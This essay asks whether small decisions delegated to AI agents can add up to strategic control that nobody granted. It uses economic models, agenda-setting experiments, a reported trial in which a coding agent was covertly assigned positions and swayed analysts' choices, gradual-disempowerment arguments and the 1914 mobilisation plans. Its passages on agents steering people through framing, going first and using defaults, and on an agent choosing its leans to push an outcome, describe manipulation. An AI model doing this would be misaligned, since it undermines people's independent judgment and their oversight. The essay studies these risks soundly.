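# Do many small delegated decisions add up to strategic control nobody granted?

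## How small decisions could become large ones

Delegating means handing over a decision while keeping the formal right to overrule the result. Governments delegate to agencies, generals to officers, investors to trading programs, and companies increasingly to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions to carry out tasks over many steps. The party that hands over the decision is the principal, and whoever or whatever receives it is the delegate. Principals usually hand over the small decisions and mean to keep the large ones, but economists have long doubted that this division lasts. Some AI safety researchers now go further, fearing that a long series of modest handovers to machines, each of them sensible, could leave people formally in charge of institutions they no longer control.

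Suppose the director of a research institute has an assistant whose only job is to book meetings. Sixty requests come in each week, and the director has room for fifteen. The assistant has no opinion about the institute's future, and favours people who reply promptly, can do mornings and got on well with the director last time. After a year, the director has met the head of the imaging group forty times and the head of the field station twice. Then the institute gets money for one new building. The director personally decides, after real thought, to give it to imaging, based on what those meetings taught. The assistant's bookings have therefore influenced the decision, although nobody gave the assistant a say in it.

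A tactical decision is about how to reach a goal someone else has set. A strategic decision sets the goal or determines which later choices remain open. Booking imaging for Tuesday at ten is tactical. The year of bookings comes close to being strategic, because it determined which plans the director knew well enough to back.

The director kept what economists call formal authority, the recognised right to decide. Some of the real authority, meaning effective control over what is decided, had moved. Drift is the name for a gradual shift of that kind, in which real authority leaves the principal while formal authority stays where it was. (Political scientists use the word in narrower senses: bureaucratic drift is an agency's departure from what the legislature that passed a law intended, and legislative drift is the shift of later legislatures away from what that earlier one wanted.)

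### Kahn's railway

The economist Alfred Kahn described the basic problem in a 1966 article, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* retells the case behind it. In the 1950s, Ithaca, New York, had a passenger railway that was slow and uncomfortable but was the only way into town that worked in all weather. People took the car, the bus or the plane when conditions were good and used the train when they were not. That was too little business to keep the line running, and it closed in May 1959. The people who had usually chosen other transport were dismayed to lose it.

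Each traveller had decided only how to make one trip, but together those decisions determined whether the railway stayed open. Kahn argued that a hundred people's small choices can add up to a large outcome that the same people would have voted down if asked. He proposed testing for this by asking each resident how much they would have pledged per year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the line open. If the pledges exceeded what people spent on fares, the closure went against their wishes.

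The travellers in Ithaca made their own small choices instead of delegating them, and no one gained power as a result. The case shows that small decisions can add up to a large unwanted one, but it doesn't show whether anyone can gain influence that way.

### How real authority moves

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) sets out the standard model of delegated decisions, in which a principal and a delegate must choose one of several projects. Before anyone investigates, the projects all look alike, and at least one is so bad that picking blind is worse than doing nothing. Both parties then investigate, which takes effort. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the delegate has probability e. The delegate then recommends a project.

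If the principal is informed, she picks the project she prefers and can ignore the recommendation. If only the delegate is informed, the principal does best to approve the proposal, because on average it benefits her and a project picked blindly would not. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The delegate's proposal therefore prevails with probability (1−E)e, where E is the probability that the principal is informed and e is the probability that the delegate is.

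Suppose the principal takes on more work and its chance of being informed falls from 0.6 to 0.05, while the delegate is informed nine times in ten (e = 0.9).

| Principal informed (E) | Principal's own choice | Delegate's proposal prevails, (1−E)e | No project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.095 |

The delegate's share rises from about a third to about 86 percent, although no rule changes and the person who delegated can still overrule any proposal. Instead, she ratifies proposals, meaning she approves them without judging them independently.

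How much the fall in E hurts the principal depends on how closely her interests match the delegate's. Aghion and Tirole use α for the fraction of her maximum gain that she can expect from the delegate's favourite project. Before counting the effort she saves, the fall in E lowers her expected gain from 94 to 86 percent of the maximum when α is 0.95, and from 78 to 48 percent when α is 0.5.

The model also offers a good argument for letting this happen. A delegate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, so e rises as E falls. Aghion and Tirole show that the best-run organisation in their model is always somewhat overloaded, because an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere. A principal who loses real authority may therefore gain a delegate who investigates more. But the model covers only a single decision, so it explains how a delegate comes to settle one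 question, not how settling many small ones could decide a large one.

### Path dependence

One way for small choices to pile up is path dependence, where earlier choices make some later choices cheap and others costly or impossible. The usual formal treatment comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied two technologies, A and B, that each improve as more people adopt them. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a version with numbers:

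1. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A. To them A is worth 10 at the start and B is worth 8. For the other half the values are reversed.
2. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everybody.
3. At first people follow their own taste, and the lead wanders back and forth by chance.
4. Once A is more than twenty adoptions ahead, its lead is worth more than the 2 points of natural preference. Now even those who like B better choose A, which widens the gap, and everyone who comes later does the same.

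The market ends up with one technology, and which one depends on who happens to adopt early. If technology A gains a lead of only ten adoptions by luck, it has about a 75% chance of winning permanently.

In a second version everyone has the same tastes, and the outcome is plainly bad. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. Each newcomer sensibly takes A. After ninety adoptions the next person gets 19 from A, but would have got 31 from B if the others had chosen B. At the start, a subsidy of just over 6 would have tipped a newcomer to B, but after ninety adoptions it takes more than 15. In an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) drew the policy lesson that small subsidies do nothing once a market has locked in, and that large ones may just drive out the other technology.

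Economists disagree about how often this happens. In a 1995 exchange that Puffert recounts, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people with foresight will avoid a bad outcome if they can coordinate, since whoever owns the better technology can profit by paying the early adopters. They also challenged the favourite example, the QWERTY keyboard, by showing that the evidence for a much better rival layout was poor. Puffert replies that foresight is usually missing in the cases that matter. His stronger example is railway gauge. George Stephenson had worked on coal tramways near Newcastle with rails four feet eight and a half inches apart, and he kept that width for the first modern railways out of habit. Engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge ever since, but over half of the world's track still has Stephenson's.

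Delegation looks to me like a hard case for the objection, because the two things Liebowitz and Margolis rely on tend to belong to different parties.

The delegate sees each small choice coming but isn't responsible for asking where the choices lead, and the principal, who could coordinate them, isn't monitoring them.

### Option framing and pace

A delegate can also shape a decision that the principal makes in person, by choosing which options to present, in what order and with what default. This is called option framing. If an assistant offers the director "imaging on Tuesday or imaging on Thursday", the director picks the day, but the assistant has already decided that imaging will happen. In political science, the agenda-setter model describes the same power, held by a proposer who alone decides what goes to a vote.

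*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the idea to companies that buy AI systems for advice. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers keep their sign-off. Park also adds the vendor, which is missing from the older models and whose training limits which recommendations the system will give. The more consistently a system recommends one option, the harder it is to shift. If it recommends an option 90 percent of the time under neutral wording, bringing it to even odds takes a shift of 0.51 nats, a unit of distance between probability distributions. At 99 percent, it takes 1.61 nats. Park then compared an open model before and after the training that vendors use to instil values such as honesty and harm avoidance. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the business context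 called for it. The scenarios were constructed, so they provide little evidence of how often managers would have wanted a different answer, but they make it plausible that a vendor can end up with influence over a company's decisions.

Another factor is pace, meaning the speed and volume of decisions relative to the principal's capacity to review them. The overload discussed earlier covers volume. For speed, Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who can start checking only after she receives the proposal, while the project loses value with every day of delay. Say she has a 10 percent chance per day of finding out what the project is really worth, and α is 0.8. Leaving out interest, their formula implies that she should check only if the project has more than forty days of useful life. Most tactical decisions have far less, so approving each one unread is the correct policy when it is considered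 on its own.

All of these principals behave rationally. Real ones may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Unlike a principal who ratifies decisions because she is overloaded, a principal with this bias has the evidence and defers anyway. Aghion and Tirole's informed principal never does this. If she did so in a quarter of the cases where both parties were informed, with E at 0.6 and e at 0.9, the delegate's share would rise from 0.36 to about 0.50. Giving her more time to investigate would only partly reduce it.

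### Effect without control

Tactical decisions have a strategic effect when they lead to a large consequence, whether or not anyone steers it. Strategic control requires more, namely the ability to set goals, change them and reliably reach them. This definition is based on *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which defines control as the ability to "set and get goals". Under the paper's definition, the goal must be attainable, it must not be something that would happen anyway, and reaching it must not come down to luck.

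By that standard, Stephenson's habit had an enormous strategic effect but gives nobody control over railways today. The assistant also had an effect, but never had a goal for the institute. If the assistant noticed the pattern, decided that the field station should get the next building, and could use the diary to make that happen, it would have strategic control while doing the same job. An observer who saw only the bookings might not be able to tell the two cases apart.

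Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without anyone else gaining it. The director lost some control over the institute's direction in the year of the bookings, regardless of what the assistant wanted. Evidence that a principal lost control is therefore not by itself evidence that the delegate has it, though much writing about AI treats the two as the same.

### The strong claim and a reply

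*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the most far-reaching version of the worry. It argues that AI could permanently strip humanity of its influence without a sudden leap in capability or any AI system plotting to take power. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems depend on human work and thought, which gives people leverage without their having to ask for it.

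AI that does people's work better and more cheaply weakens their influence over institutions. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens are represented. Where existing incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems would pursue those outcomes more effectively. Companies that grow rich this way can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion, which spreads the damage further. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and cannot regain that power.

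Delegation drives much of this. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that doesn't, so each handover makes sense to whoever makes it, just as each car trip in Ithaca made sense to the traveller. Kulveit and colleagues also expect supervision to fail because AI labour will be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to follow. They argue from mechanisms, and most of what they describe has yet to happen. They put labour's share of US output at around 60 percent for over a century, and they acknowledge that people still make most economic decisions.

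One reply is that the principal loses nothing by delegating as long as they can still reset the goals. Chin and colleagues provide grounds for this reply, though they were not responding to Kulveit and colleagues. They observe that control exists at several levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a company that lets software plan every delivery route can still decide to stop delivering on Sundays. On this view, the director could restore any lost control with a firm instruction.

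I think the reply is right as far as it goes, and that everything turns on the word "can".

 

In Chin and colleagues' account, a principal resetting a goal needs the right to announce a new one and the ability to see what is happening, decide, and intervene with enough force to matter. Its subordinate parts must also have goals that fit the new one. A board that changes course when all its contracts, software and staff skills serve the old course has formal authority to reset the goal but may lack real authority to do so.

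The cost of reversing decisions also matters. Aghion and Tirole consider an arrangement in which the delegate acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the result afterwards at a cost. She does so only when her loss from the decision exceeds that cost, which is sensible for a single decision. But if each of fifty decisions loses her 1 and each reversal costs 3, she reverses none and loses 50. She might gladly have accepted a cost of 20 to undo them as a group, but no one presents them to her that way. If the decisions build on one another, the cost of reversal also rises in the way Arthur described.

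*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) also disputes the strong claim, arguing that gradual scenarios count only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who notice, organise and fight back. Kulveit and colleagues do consider why people would not coordinate to stop the process, and answer that pressure in each system undermines resistance in the others. Still, history supports Jedlička's objection for losses that people can see, such as jobs. The objection is weaker for a meeting schedule or a default setting, which few people would recognise as something to resist.

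### Five questions for any case

Telling drift apart from ordinary delegation takes evidence about particular cases, and five questions bring out the differences:

1. What did the principal delegate? An outcome that the principal knowingly authorised is not drift, however large it turns out to be.
2. What larger outcome followed? The small decisions must have helped to produce it. Imaging may simply have had the better plan for the building.
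3. Would the principal have refused that outcome if asked beforehand? This is Kahn's test, and often the hardest to apply, since principals tend to defend afterwards what they have already approved.
4. What would reversal have cost? The figure early on, when someone could first have noticed, may differ greatly from the figure later.
5. Who ended up with the influence? It may be the delegate, a vendor, a bystander such as the imaging group, or no one at all. Only a party that could set a goal and reliably reach it has strategic control.

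## Experiments on who frames the options

Option framing is the easiest of these mechanisms to test, because a researcher can change the questions people vote on without changing their preferences. *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977), by the legal scholar Michael Levine and the economist Charles Plott, describes a test with a real flying club that had to choose how many planes to have and which models. Levine and Plott designed the meeting's agenda, which set the questions and the order in which members voted on them. They predicted which fleet the club would choose if it kept to that order, and the club chose that fleet.

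The prediction depended on how people vote when one question covers several options. Levine and Plott allowed for three habits. Some people vote for the side that contains their favourite option, some vote against the side that contains their least favourite, and some compare the average value of the two sides. A designer who knows roughly what members want and how common each habit is can work out the probable result of a sequence of questions.

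An invented club of fifteen members shows how this works.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | All four-seaters | Mixed fleet | All six-seaters |
| 5 | All six-seaters | Mixed fleet | All four-seaters |
| 4 | Mixed fleet | All six-seaters | All four-seaters |

In a straight vote, the mixed fleet would beat all six-seaters by ten to five and all four-seaters by nine to six. But suppose the club first votes on the harmless-looking question of whether all the planes should be the same model. If everyone votes for the side that contains their favourite, the yes side wins by eleven to four, which eliminates the mixed fleet. The club then chooses six-seaters over four-seaters by nine to six, even though two thirds of its members would have preferred the mixed fleet to all six-seaters.

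The same agenda fails if four of the eleven members who said yes vote no instead, which they might do because the "yes" side also contains the fleet they like least. The mixed fleet then wins. No order of questions would let the designer get a fleet of all four-seaters, because nine of the fifteen members rank that option last.

Levine and Plott knew the real members' preferences only from questionnaires, so they could not be sure how people would vote. The club also made its decision only once, under one agenda, so the vote by itself doesn't prove that the order of questions made the difference.

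Plott and Levine dealt with both problems in a laboratory follow-up, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They paid each participant an amount that depended on which option the committee chose. This let them set people's preferences instead of asking about them, and committees with the same preferences chose different options under different agendas. However, the model gives only the odds of each result, so an agenda that includes a close vote may not produce the intended result.

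Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt found a more serious limit in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments* (1989). In a committee's first meeting, people voted for the side that included their favourite option, even when they knew everyone else's preferences, and the agenda produced the intended result. When the same committee met repeatedly with the same preferences and agenda, some members began to vote with the final result in mind, and the agenda could stop producing that result. In the invented club, the six who want four-seaters would eventually notice that saying yes always gets them six-seaters. Saying no would get them the mixed fleet, which they prefer.

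The club's members had delegated only the drafting of the questions. At that one meeting, the drafters had something close to strategic control because, unlike the assistant with the diary, they had a result in mind and a method of reaching it that later worked in the laboratory. Reversing the decision would have taken another meeting before the club bought the planes, and much more afterwards.

### A proposal and a fallback

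The club could vote on several questions, but voters have less choice in the agenda-setter model, which Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal introduced in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). One party makes a single proposal, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback takes effect. Romer and Rosenthal had public budgets in mind, and assumed that the agency wants as much money as possible and that one typical voter can represent the majority's wishes.

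Suppose the voter's ideal budget is 50, the fallback is 20, and the voter minds overspending as much as underspending. Rejecting the proposal leaves the budget 30 below the ideal, so the voter will accept anything up to 30 above it. An agency that knows this asks for 80, or slightly less to avoid a tie. The voter has a veto, understands the choice and votes in their own interest, but the budget is still 60 percent larger than they wanted.

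The highest budget the agency can get is twice the ideal minus the fallback, so raising the fallback lowers that maximum by the same amount.

| Fallback | Highest budget the voter approves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 |

With a fallback of 50, the agency gains nothing from its monopoly on proposals. With a fallback of 70, the voter would reject anything higher, so the agency does best to leave the fallback in place. If each unit of overspending bothers the voter twice as much as a unit of underspending, the most the voter will accept with a fallback of 20 is 65 instead of 80.

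The right to amend changes the result, because a voter who can replace 80 with 50 will do so, whatever the fallback. In practice amending takes effort, and the more effort it takes, the more power the agency keeps. If the voter would accept 10 units of overspending to avoid working out and defending an amendment, the agency can ask for 60 and get it.

Most delegation resembles this last version. A director offered imaging on Tuesday or Thursday can still ask for the field station instead. The assistant's power comes from the effort of asking and from what happens if the director picks neither day. If the slot would stay empty, both options look good by comparison.

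Romer and Rosenthal tested the model on Oregon's school districts in *Median Voters or Budget Maximizers* (1982). State law let each district collect a base amount of tax that grew by a fixed percentage every year. A district that wanted more had to ask its voters, and if they refused, it got only the base. In some districts, the base was too low to keep the schools open. Romer and Rosenthal found that spending was higher in these districts, as the model predicts. If voters had been getting the budget they wanted, the base should have made no difference.

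This is good evidence that the fallback matters, but not that school boards controlled the result. A district's base depended on its history, and districts with an outdated base may have differed in other ways that raised spending. Oregon voters also rejected budgets, sometimes repeatedly, which would never happen to a board that knew exactly how much they would accept.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

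Voters in both of these cases know they are voting on someone else's questions, but a person working with an AI agent may not see the agent as a proposer. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent writes the code and gives advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested that assumption in a randomised trial with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

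They asked 50 analysts to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it. About 40 percent of the members had enrolled. The board wanted to see productivity rise by roughly 3 to 4 percent, but had not said how to measure productivity. On the way to a recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices with two defensible answers each:

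| Choice | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare their levels and adjust for other differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts the same | Larger producers count for more |

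Each of these choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, more than enough to carry it across the board's threshold. Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that such choices can change a recommendation even when all the code and calculations are correct.

For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to make the best honest case for that answer, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The coin flip also decided which way the agent would lean on the final recommendation. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

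On the four analytical choices, the analysts sided with the agent 86 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. That means an option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, analysts who had already taken a position switched sides in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

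According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report, all the participants had passed a test on causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with what causes what, and 90 percent rated themselves proficient or expert. But just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, and the participants were new to farming. An agricultural economist might well have had firmer views on yield per hectare. But within this group, neither experience nor education nor trust in AI reliably predicted who would resist.

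Part of the explanation is that the agent usually spoke first. On 77 percent of the choices it stated a position before the analyst had, and it seldom explained why a competent colleague might prefer the alternative. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first number mentioned in a discussion pulls later estimates towards it. The analysts did little to counter the effect, and on 39 percent of the choices they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

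Participants remembered most of their choices accurately afterwards. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify what they had done, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Slightly more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. None suspected that somebody had assigned the agent its views.

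They were not necessarily fooled. An analyst who accepts a good argument for yield per hectare and later repeats it is behaving much as people do with colleagues. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Either way, the analyst's signature is poor evidence of independent judgment.

The final recommendation was harder to move. The agent's lean shifted the analysts' choice by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), and a difference at least that large would turn up about 7 percent of the time if the lean had no effect. Analysts were also 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate when the agent leaned that way, but the evidence for this was weaker still (p = 0.110). The board's threshold probably explains much of the resistance, since analysts had no such rule for choosing the measure or the method. Once an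 analyst had an estimate of, say, 6 percent, the board's rule favored extending the service, and the agent had to argue against it.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites the headline figure of 86 percent when discussing large decisions that AI companies reserve for people, such as whether to release a model. It says that people chose the option their agent had been covertly assigned to favour, but does not mention that the figure covers only the four analytical choices. The part of the trial most like a release decision is the recommendation, where the direct effect was much smaller and may have been chance.

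The agent's effect on the work itself was mostly good. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, compares the 50 analysts with eleven people who chose to do the task without AI. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55 percent of the analyses done without AI and 6 percent of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The comparison is weak because the group without AI was small and self-selected. Still, the difference in quality is large and gives analysts a sensible reason to listen to the agent. Aghion and Tirole's busy principal accepts proposals for much the same reason.

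The trial was also limited to one task with synthetic data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The most important limit is that they told the agent to take a side, and an agent without that instruction might argue less insistently. But it would still not be neutral. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs.

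### From one decision to many

Using only the four coin flips on the analytical choices, Herdagdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. The agent therefore influenced the recommendation mainly through the small choices that came before it, where the analysts had little reason to resist.

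This is the same pattern as the director and the diary, but it took only an hour. A few tactical choices, none of them wrong, did much to determine a decision that the analyst made in person. The analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance, and it rests on at most 50 recommendations, so it should be repeated before anyone relies on the exact figure.

The trial also shows a strategic effect without strategic control, because the coin set each lean separately and nobody was steering the cooperative towards either result. In some sessions, some of the four leans must have raised the estimate while others lowered it. An agent that wanted the service to continue would have picked all four leans to raise the estimate, and would presumably have had more influence than any single lean did. The trial didn't test this, and an analyst might have become suspicious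 of advice that always pushed the same way.

The analysts probably wouldn't have refused the outcome if asked beforehand, since both answers to every question were defensible and most of them felt that the recommendation was their own. But the board had delegated the evaluation to the analyst, who delegated much of it to the agent, and a board that cares about farmers' costs might object strongly to a decision based on yield per hectare. It could check whether the choice of measure changed the recommendation by asking for the analysis to be rerun with the other one, which takes minutes. Finding this out after the cooperative has hired advisers for every farm would be far more expensive.

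Four choices within one task are far fewer than a year of delegated work would involve. The setter model helps show what else would have to happen for control to accumulate. Suppose the agency proposes a budget every year, and each approved budget becomes the next year's fallback. In the first year it gets 80. In the second year the voter can keep the budget at 80 by rejecting the proposal, and will accept nothing larger. The agency makes one big gain and no more, however many proposals it makes. If the fallback instead returns to 20 each year, the agency gets 80 every time, which is expensive for the voter but doesn't grow.

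Growth requires the voter to change. Let the fallback return to 20 each year, and let the voter's ideal move halfway towards whatever budget they have just lived with:

| Year | Voter's ideal | Budget approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80 |
| 2 | 65 | 110 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 155 |

Now every approval makes the next one larger. The voter never approves a budget they consider worse than the fallback, but by the third year they approve more than three times what they originally wanted. The halfway rule is invented, and real voters may well tire of high taxes instead of getting used to them. But the example still shows that framing accumulates if each framed decision changes what the principal wants or knows, or makes the alternatives worse. In the building case, the framed decisions changed what the director knew.

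None of the three studies measured whether influence grows over time. Levine and Plott's club made only one decision. Romer and Rosenthal compared districts with better and worse fallbacks, which shows how the fallback affects a budget but not whether a board's influence grows from one vote to the next. The analysts in the Anthropic trial repeated the agent's arguments within the hour, which is consistent with a change of mind, but nobody gave them a second dataset a month later to see whether they still preferred the agent's measure. Eckel and Holt did study repetition, and found that it weakened the agenda's influence in their committees.

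Their participants faced the same choice repeatedly, knew what they wanted from it, and soon saw the result. A busy principal lacks these advantages. An analyst who accepts yield per hectare in March and a particular weighting in June never sees the recommendations that other answers would have produced. Checking the work for errors won't reveal the difference, because the work contains no errors. The kind of learning Eckel and Holt observed seems unlikely under those conditions, although no experiment has yet shown that it fails to happen.

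Influence can also add up across people instead of over time, and the case for this is stronger. In the trial, coin flips decided which way the agent leaned for each analyst, so it favoured neither answer across the whole group. In ordinary use, an agent has roughly the same leans everywhere. If a thousand analysts work with it and most follow its defaults, their reports will tend to agree, and a reader may take that agreement for independent confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this false consensus. A cooperative could guard against it by telling its analysts to try both measures, but someone there would first have to realise that there was a choice of measure.

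Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the expert's view before offering their own. In the setter model, this makes amending easier, because the expert already has a second option worked out. But it doesn't address options the agent never mentions, or questions it answers without telling anyone there was a question.

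## Mobilisation plans and the decision for war in 1914

A delegate can also remove options years before the principal needs them. In peacetime, the general staffs of Europe's armies planned wars down to which railway line would carry each army corps and where it would get off. Monarchs and ministers kept the right to decide whether to fight, and against whom. In the last days of peace in 1914, the rulers of Russia and Germany each tried to order something smaller than the plans provided for, and their officers told them it was impossible.

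The crisis began on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and declared war on it a month later. Russia backed Serbia and had an alliance with France, while Germany backed Austria-Hungary. Before fighting on a large scale, each of these powers had to mobilise, which meant calling up reservists and sending them to the frontier by train. A single German corps needed about 6,000 railway wagons, according to the magazine site HistoryNet. The whole deployment took 11,000 trains, running ten minutes apart, according to a popular account on the blog Chicago Boyz (2018).

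Germany's planners expected Russia to assemble its army more slowly than Germany would. Under the Schlieffen Plan, seven of Germany's eight armies would therefore go west, march through neutral Belgium and defeat France before turning on Russia. Since this left the east thinly defended, every day that Russia prepared while Germany waited made the plan more dangerous.

### Russia's partial mobilisation

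On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided to stand by Serbia even at the risk of war, and ordered secret preparations that would speed up a later mobilisation. Sergei Sazonov, the foreign minister, also wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany, by mobilising only the thirteen corps meant for use against Austria-Hungary. Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had been chief of the General Staff only since March, told him this could be done.

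Yanushkevich's own specialists disagreed. Russian officers had been revising mobilisation schedules for decades, and the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes one from 1890 that already had two versions, depending on where Germany attacked first. Both versions of the plan in force in 1914 assumed a war against Germany and Austria-Hungary together, and nobody had prepared a schedule for Austria-Hungary alone. The specialists argued that improvising one would disrupt any later general mobilisation, because both would draw on the same railways and reservists. If Germany then came to its ally's aid, Russia would be unable to defend its German frontier.

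Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July, and Russia turned to the partial mobilisation. By the evening of the 29th, the generals had persuaded Tsar Nicholas II to approve general mobilisation instead. He cancelled it within hours, after a telegram from his cousin, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, and let only the partial mobilisation go ahead. The next afternoon Sazonov, who now agreed with the generals, argued their case again. Nicholas replied that he did not want the moral responsibility for sending thousands of men to their deaths, and then gave way. Yanushkevich had told Sazonov that once he had the order he would smash his telephone, so that nobody could cancel the order a second time.

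The Tsar made the decision himself, but his officers had already narrowed his options. They told him that the only limited option would leave the country defenceless, and neither he nor Sazonov knew enough about railways to dispute this. The officers may well have been right, but the problem existed only because earlier planners had never written a schedule for the limited mobilisation he now wanted.

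A workable partial mobilisation might not have kept the peace. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, wrote a memorandum on where the crisis was heading, which his widow later published in *Erinnerungen* (Moltke, 1922), a collection of his papers. It sets out a chain of events:

1. Austria-Hungary has mobilised eight corps against Serbia, and Russia is preparing twelve of its own, by Moltke's count, to stop it.
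2. Austria-Hungary cannot invade Serbia safely without mobilising the other half of its army against Russia.
3. War between the two then becomes unavoidable, and Germany must mobilise to save its ally.
4. Russia mobilises the rest of its army and can say that Germany is attacking it, which brings in France.

Moltke thought only a near-miracle could stop this. He added that Germany's military position was getting worse "from day to day" as its neighbours prepared. By his reasoning, Russia's partial mobilisation would have led to a general war as surely as the full one did, but through more steps.

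But the third step was a political choice, which Moltke presented as an obligation. Herwig (2011) points out in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?* that the treaty required Germany to help only if another power attacked Austria-Hungary without provocation. Italy, the third member of the alliance, considered the attack on Serbia a provocation and stayed neutral. A chancellor who took the memorandum at face value would have missed the option of declining to help.

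### The Kaiser's demand

Germany ordered its own mobilisation on the afternoon of 1 August. Moltke had already left the palace with the signed order when a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London, who reported that Britain would guarantee French neutrality. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had made no such offer, but nobody in Berlin knew that yet. The delighted Kaiser called Moltke back and told him they could now march the whole army east and fight only Russia.

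In HistoryNet's version of the exchange, Moltke answered that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised". He said the troops would reach the east as a disorganised mob without supplies, and that the existing arrangements had taken a year to complete. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different answer. The uncle, also called Helmuth von Moltke, had commanded the Prussian armies that defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870.

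The Kaiser gave way and let the troop trains keep running, but he still tried to avoid war with France. He telegraphed King George V that mobilisation had to continue for "technical reasons", as the website Weapons and Warfare recounts, but promised not to attack France if Britain guaranteed its neutrality. He also overruled Moltke by ordering the 16th Division to stop at the border of neutral Luxembourg. The plan called for the division to seize Luxembourg's railways at once, which would have been an act of war. Late that evening London made clear that there was no offer, and the Kaiser told Moltke to go ahead.

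The Kaiser could therefore halt a division but could not redirect the army from west to east. The General Staff had a second plan, for sending most of the army east, which it revised every year until 1913. It stopped because it was short of time and its officers thought that a war with Russia would bring in France anyway. As in Arthur's model of competing technologies, the option already in favour kept improving while its rival fell further behind. HistoryNet says the eastern plan was drawn up as carefully as the western one. That was true in earlier years, but HistoryNet omits that the plan was more than a year out of date by the outbreak of war.

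The western plan survived despite doubts about it. In his essay in Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), *New Light on 1914?*, Marc Trachtenberg cites research showing that some General Staff studies had judged the plan's central aim, surrounding and destroying the French army, unachievable. Moltke also feared a long war. By August 1914, however, the western plan was the only one with up-to-date timetables.

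### Was it really impossible?

In 1925 General Hermann von Staabs (usually "von Staab" in English accounts), a former head of the General Staff's railway department, published a book to show that Moltke had been wrong. Using tables and charts, he argued that the railways could have moved four armies, about a million men, to the east in ten days. According to HistoryNet, the department also rehearsed rerouting its trains every year, in case lines were damaged or the strategic situation changed.

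Staabs knew the subject, but he was also defending his old department's reputation, eleven years later, when he no longer risked having to prove his claim. HistoryNet wrongly describes him as the railway chief whom Moltke failed to consult in 1914. Wilhelm Groener held that post, while Staabs was commanding a division in East Prussia.

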